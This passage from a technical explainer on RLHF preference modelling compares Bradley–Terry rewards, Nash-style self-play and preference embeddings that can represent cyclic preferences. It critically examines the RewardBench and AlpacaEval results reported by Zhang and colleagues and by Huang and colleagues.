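| Bradley–Terry rewards | 42.1% | 21.2% | 36.7% |
| Comparison game | 36.6% | 18.9% | 44.5% |
| Markov chain | 36.5% | 23.8% | 39.8% |

The reward model favours A, while the other two favour C, which beats A 70% of the time. The three policies differ only modestly because the penalty is strong.

If the log-odds fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, all three methods give the same policy. Koriyama and Liang measure the departure from this case by how far U is from a sum of two functions, one for each response. The chain converges faster when this departure is smaller. Their measure doesn't test weak transitivity, because the example with 0.51, 0.51 and 0.99 has a clear ranking even though no set of scores has differences close to its log-odds.

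Koriyama and Liang's theorems show that the method is well behaved, but not that people like the resulting answers more. The chain also lacks the game's main guarantee, so its policy may lose to another policy more than half the time, even without counting the penalty. In the table, always answering C would beat the chain's policy about 55% of the time.

### Two numbers per response

A preference model that reads two responses at once takes a lot of compute to run. Eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs, and because of position bias, a careful developer would run the model on each pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 56 runs.

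Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce the cost by reading each response once and giving it several numbers, which they call a preference embedding. In the simplest version, A has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, B has b₁ and b₂, and

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(A,B))), with s(A,B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

This is the formula of Bertrand and colleagues' disc model. If the second number is 1 for every response, s(A,B) is a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the second number can be negative, the formula can also represent a cycle. These values reproduce the cycle with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7:

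| Answer | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2.197 |
| C | −0.185 | −0.847 |

For A and B, the formula gives 1 × 2.197 − 0 × 0 = 2.197, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9.

Each response can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle. A beats B if turning anticlockwise from A's arrow reaches B's in less than half a turn, so three arrows spread around the circle can each beat the next. With more numbers per response, the model adds up one such term for each pair of numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n numbers per response are enough to match any set of log-odds among n responses. In their experiments, they use between two and eight numbers per response.

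Zhang and colleagues tested the model on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately on instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The embeddings correctly predicted 100% of the test comparisons in all four sets of cycles. No ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the Bradley–Terry model could score at most 66.7%. It scored between 50.0% and 62.9%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as behaving like a random guess, though 62.9% is close to the maximum. The experiment shows that embeddings can learn cycles when the data contain them, but not that human preference data contain cycles.

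### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Embeddings can fail to represent a response that beats every response in a cycle. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three. With two numbers per response, the arrows for A, B and C surround the centre, so at least one of them is always on the wrong side of D's arrow. Huang and colleagues prove that using more numbers per response makes such a D possible for some cycles, but that however many numbers are used, there is a cycle for which no such D is possible.

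They therefore add an ordinary score r to the embedding:

s(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) + (cyclic part).

D can now beat the other three by having a high enough score, while the cyclic part represents the comparisons among them. In a test on artificial data with a cycle of three and a fourth response that beat them all, the split model and an embedding with four numbers both learned to recognise the best response first and then learned the cycle. The split model finished the first stage sooner and ended with higher accuracy. An embedding with two numbers failed to learn the cycle.

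The split resembles the Hodge decomposition used to repair cycles, but here the policy trains on both parts. The split can measure how cyclic people's preferences are only if the embeddings average to zero, because otherwise the two parts do not separate cleanly. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found averages of about 0.13 and −0.51, and they accept that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking.

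### Randomness, cost and stability

A policy that follows the equilibrium gives different answers to the same question. In the worked cycle, it gives A one time in seven, although 70% of people prefer C to A. This variation matters less for language models than it would for a search engine, because language models usually sample their words at random. It is a bigger problem when an answer has to be repeatable, as in medical advice. A developer who always took the most probable answer would get C, which 60% of people like less than B, and would lose the mixture's guarantee that no answer is preferred to it more than half the time.

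Embeddings avoid most of the extra computation needed to compare pairs, because the model processes each response only once. Self-play still requires new responses and comparisons in every round, but many forms of RLHF also generate new responses throughout training.

Stability is harder to judge. The convergence proof for Nash-MD covers an exact version of the algorithm, not a neural network that learns from samples. The theory for SPPO covers the average of all the policies, but developers use the latest one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one run with an 8-billion-parameter preference model did worse in the third round than in the second, after adjusting for length, and its average answer grew from 2,115 to 3,249 tokens. A Bradley–Terry model in the same setting also got worse in the third round, though without the jump in length, so cycles can't fully explain the decline.

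### Whether the gains come from cycles

Zhang and colleagues report that embeddings outperform Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two responses. With the best embedding size for each model, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. But each RewardBench item pairs one chosen response with one rejected response, so the items contain no cycles, and a model that gives each response a single score could in principle get every item right. The improvement must therefore come from something other than representing cycles, such as easier training or a better fit to choice probabilities that are transitive but don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

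Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2, which asks a model to pick the best of four responses in most of its categories:

| Model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| Embedding with two numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| Embedding with four numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Score plus two numbers | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Score plus four numbers | 57.12% | 70.67% |

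Embeddings no longer have a large advantage, and the split model leads Bradley–Terry by less than two points. Even that lead is hard to interpret, because when Huang and colleagues removed the design's constraint on the length of the embeddings, the larger model with four numbers scored 71.25%, more than any model in the table. Differences of about a point may reflect such details rather than cycles.

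The policies trained with these models give a similar picture. Zhang and colleagues used each kind of preference model to train the same language model for three rounds, with SPPO and with their own method, GPO, which uses average log-odds in place of win rates. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday instructions. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers:

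| Method and size of preference model | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, embedding | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| GPO, 2 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO, 8 billion | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

Policies trained with embeddings had a higher raw win rate in every row but a lower length-controlled win rate. Their answers were 17% to 65% longer, which probably explains most of the raw gains.

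Huang and colleagues report better results for the split model. With a 2-billion-parameter preference model, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, while SPPO won 42.1% with embeddings and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry. The full method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.75%.

The full method also changes the payoffs during training. In round t, it multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the weights are 2 and 0 in the first round and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this schedule scored 1.75 points higher than using both parts at full weight throughout. The best result therefore came from a method that gave the cyclic part less than half its normal weight in all three rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cycles were the main source of the gains.

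All of these comparisons also use self-play for both kinds of model, so they test whether a preference model that allows cycles guides training better than one that doesn't, but not whether self-play is better than maximising a reward.

A fairer test would include a model that is just as flexible but can't represent a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues' disc model would work if its second number were kept positive, because it would still give each response two numbers but would rank all the responses. If it did as well as the embeddings on human comparisons, the extra flexibility would explain the gains. If the embeddings did better on sets of three responses that people had compared many times, that would be evidence that real cycles matter for training.
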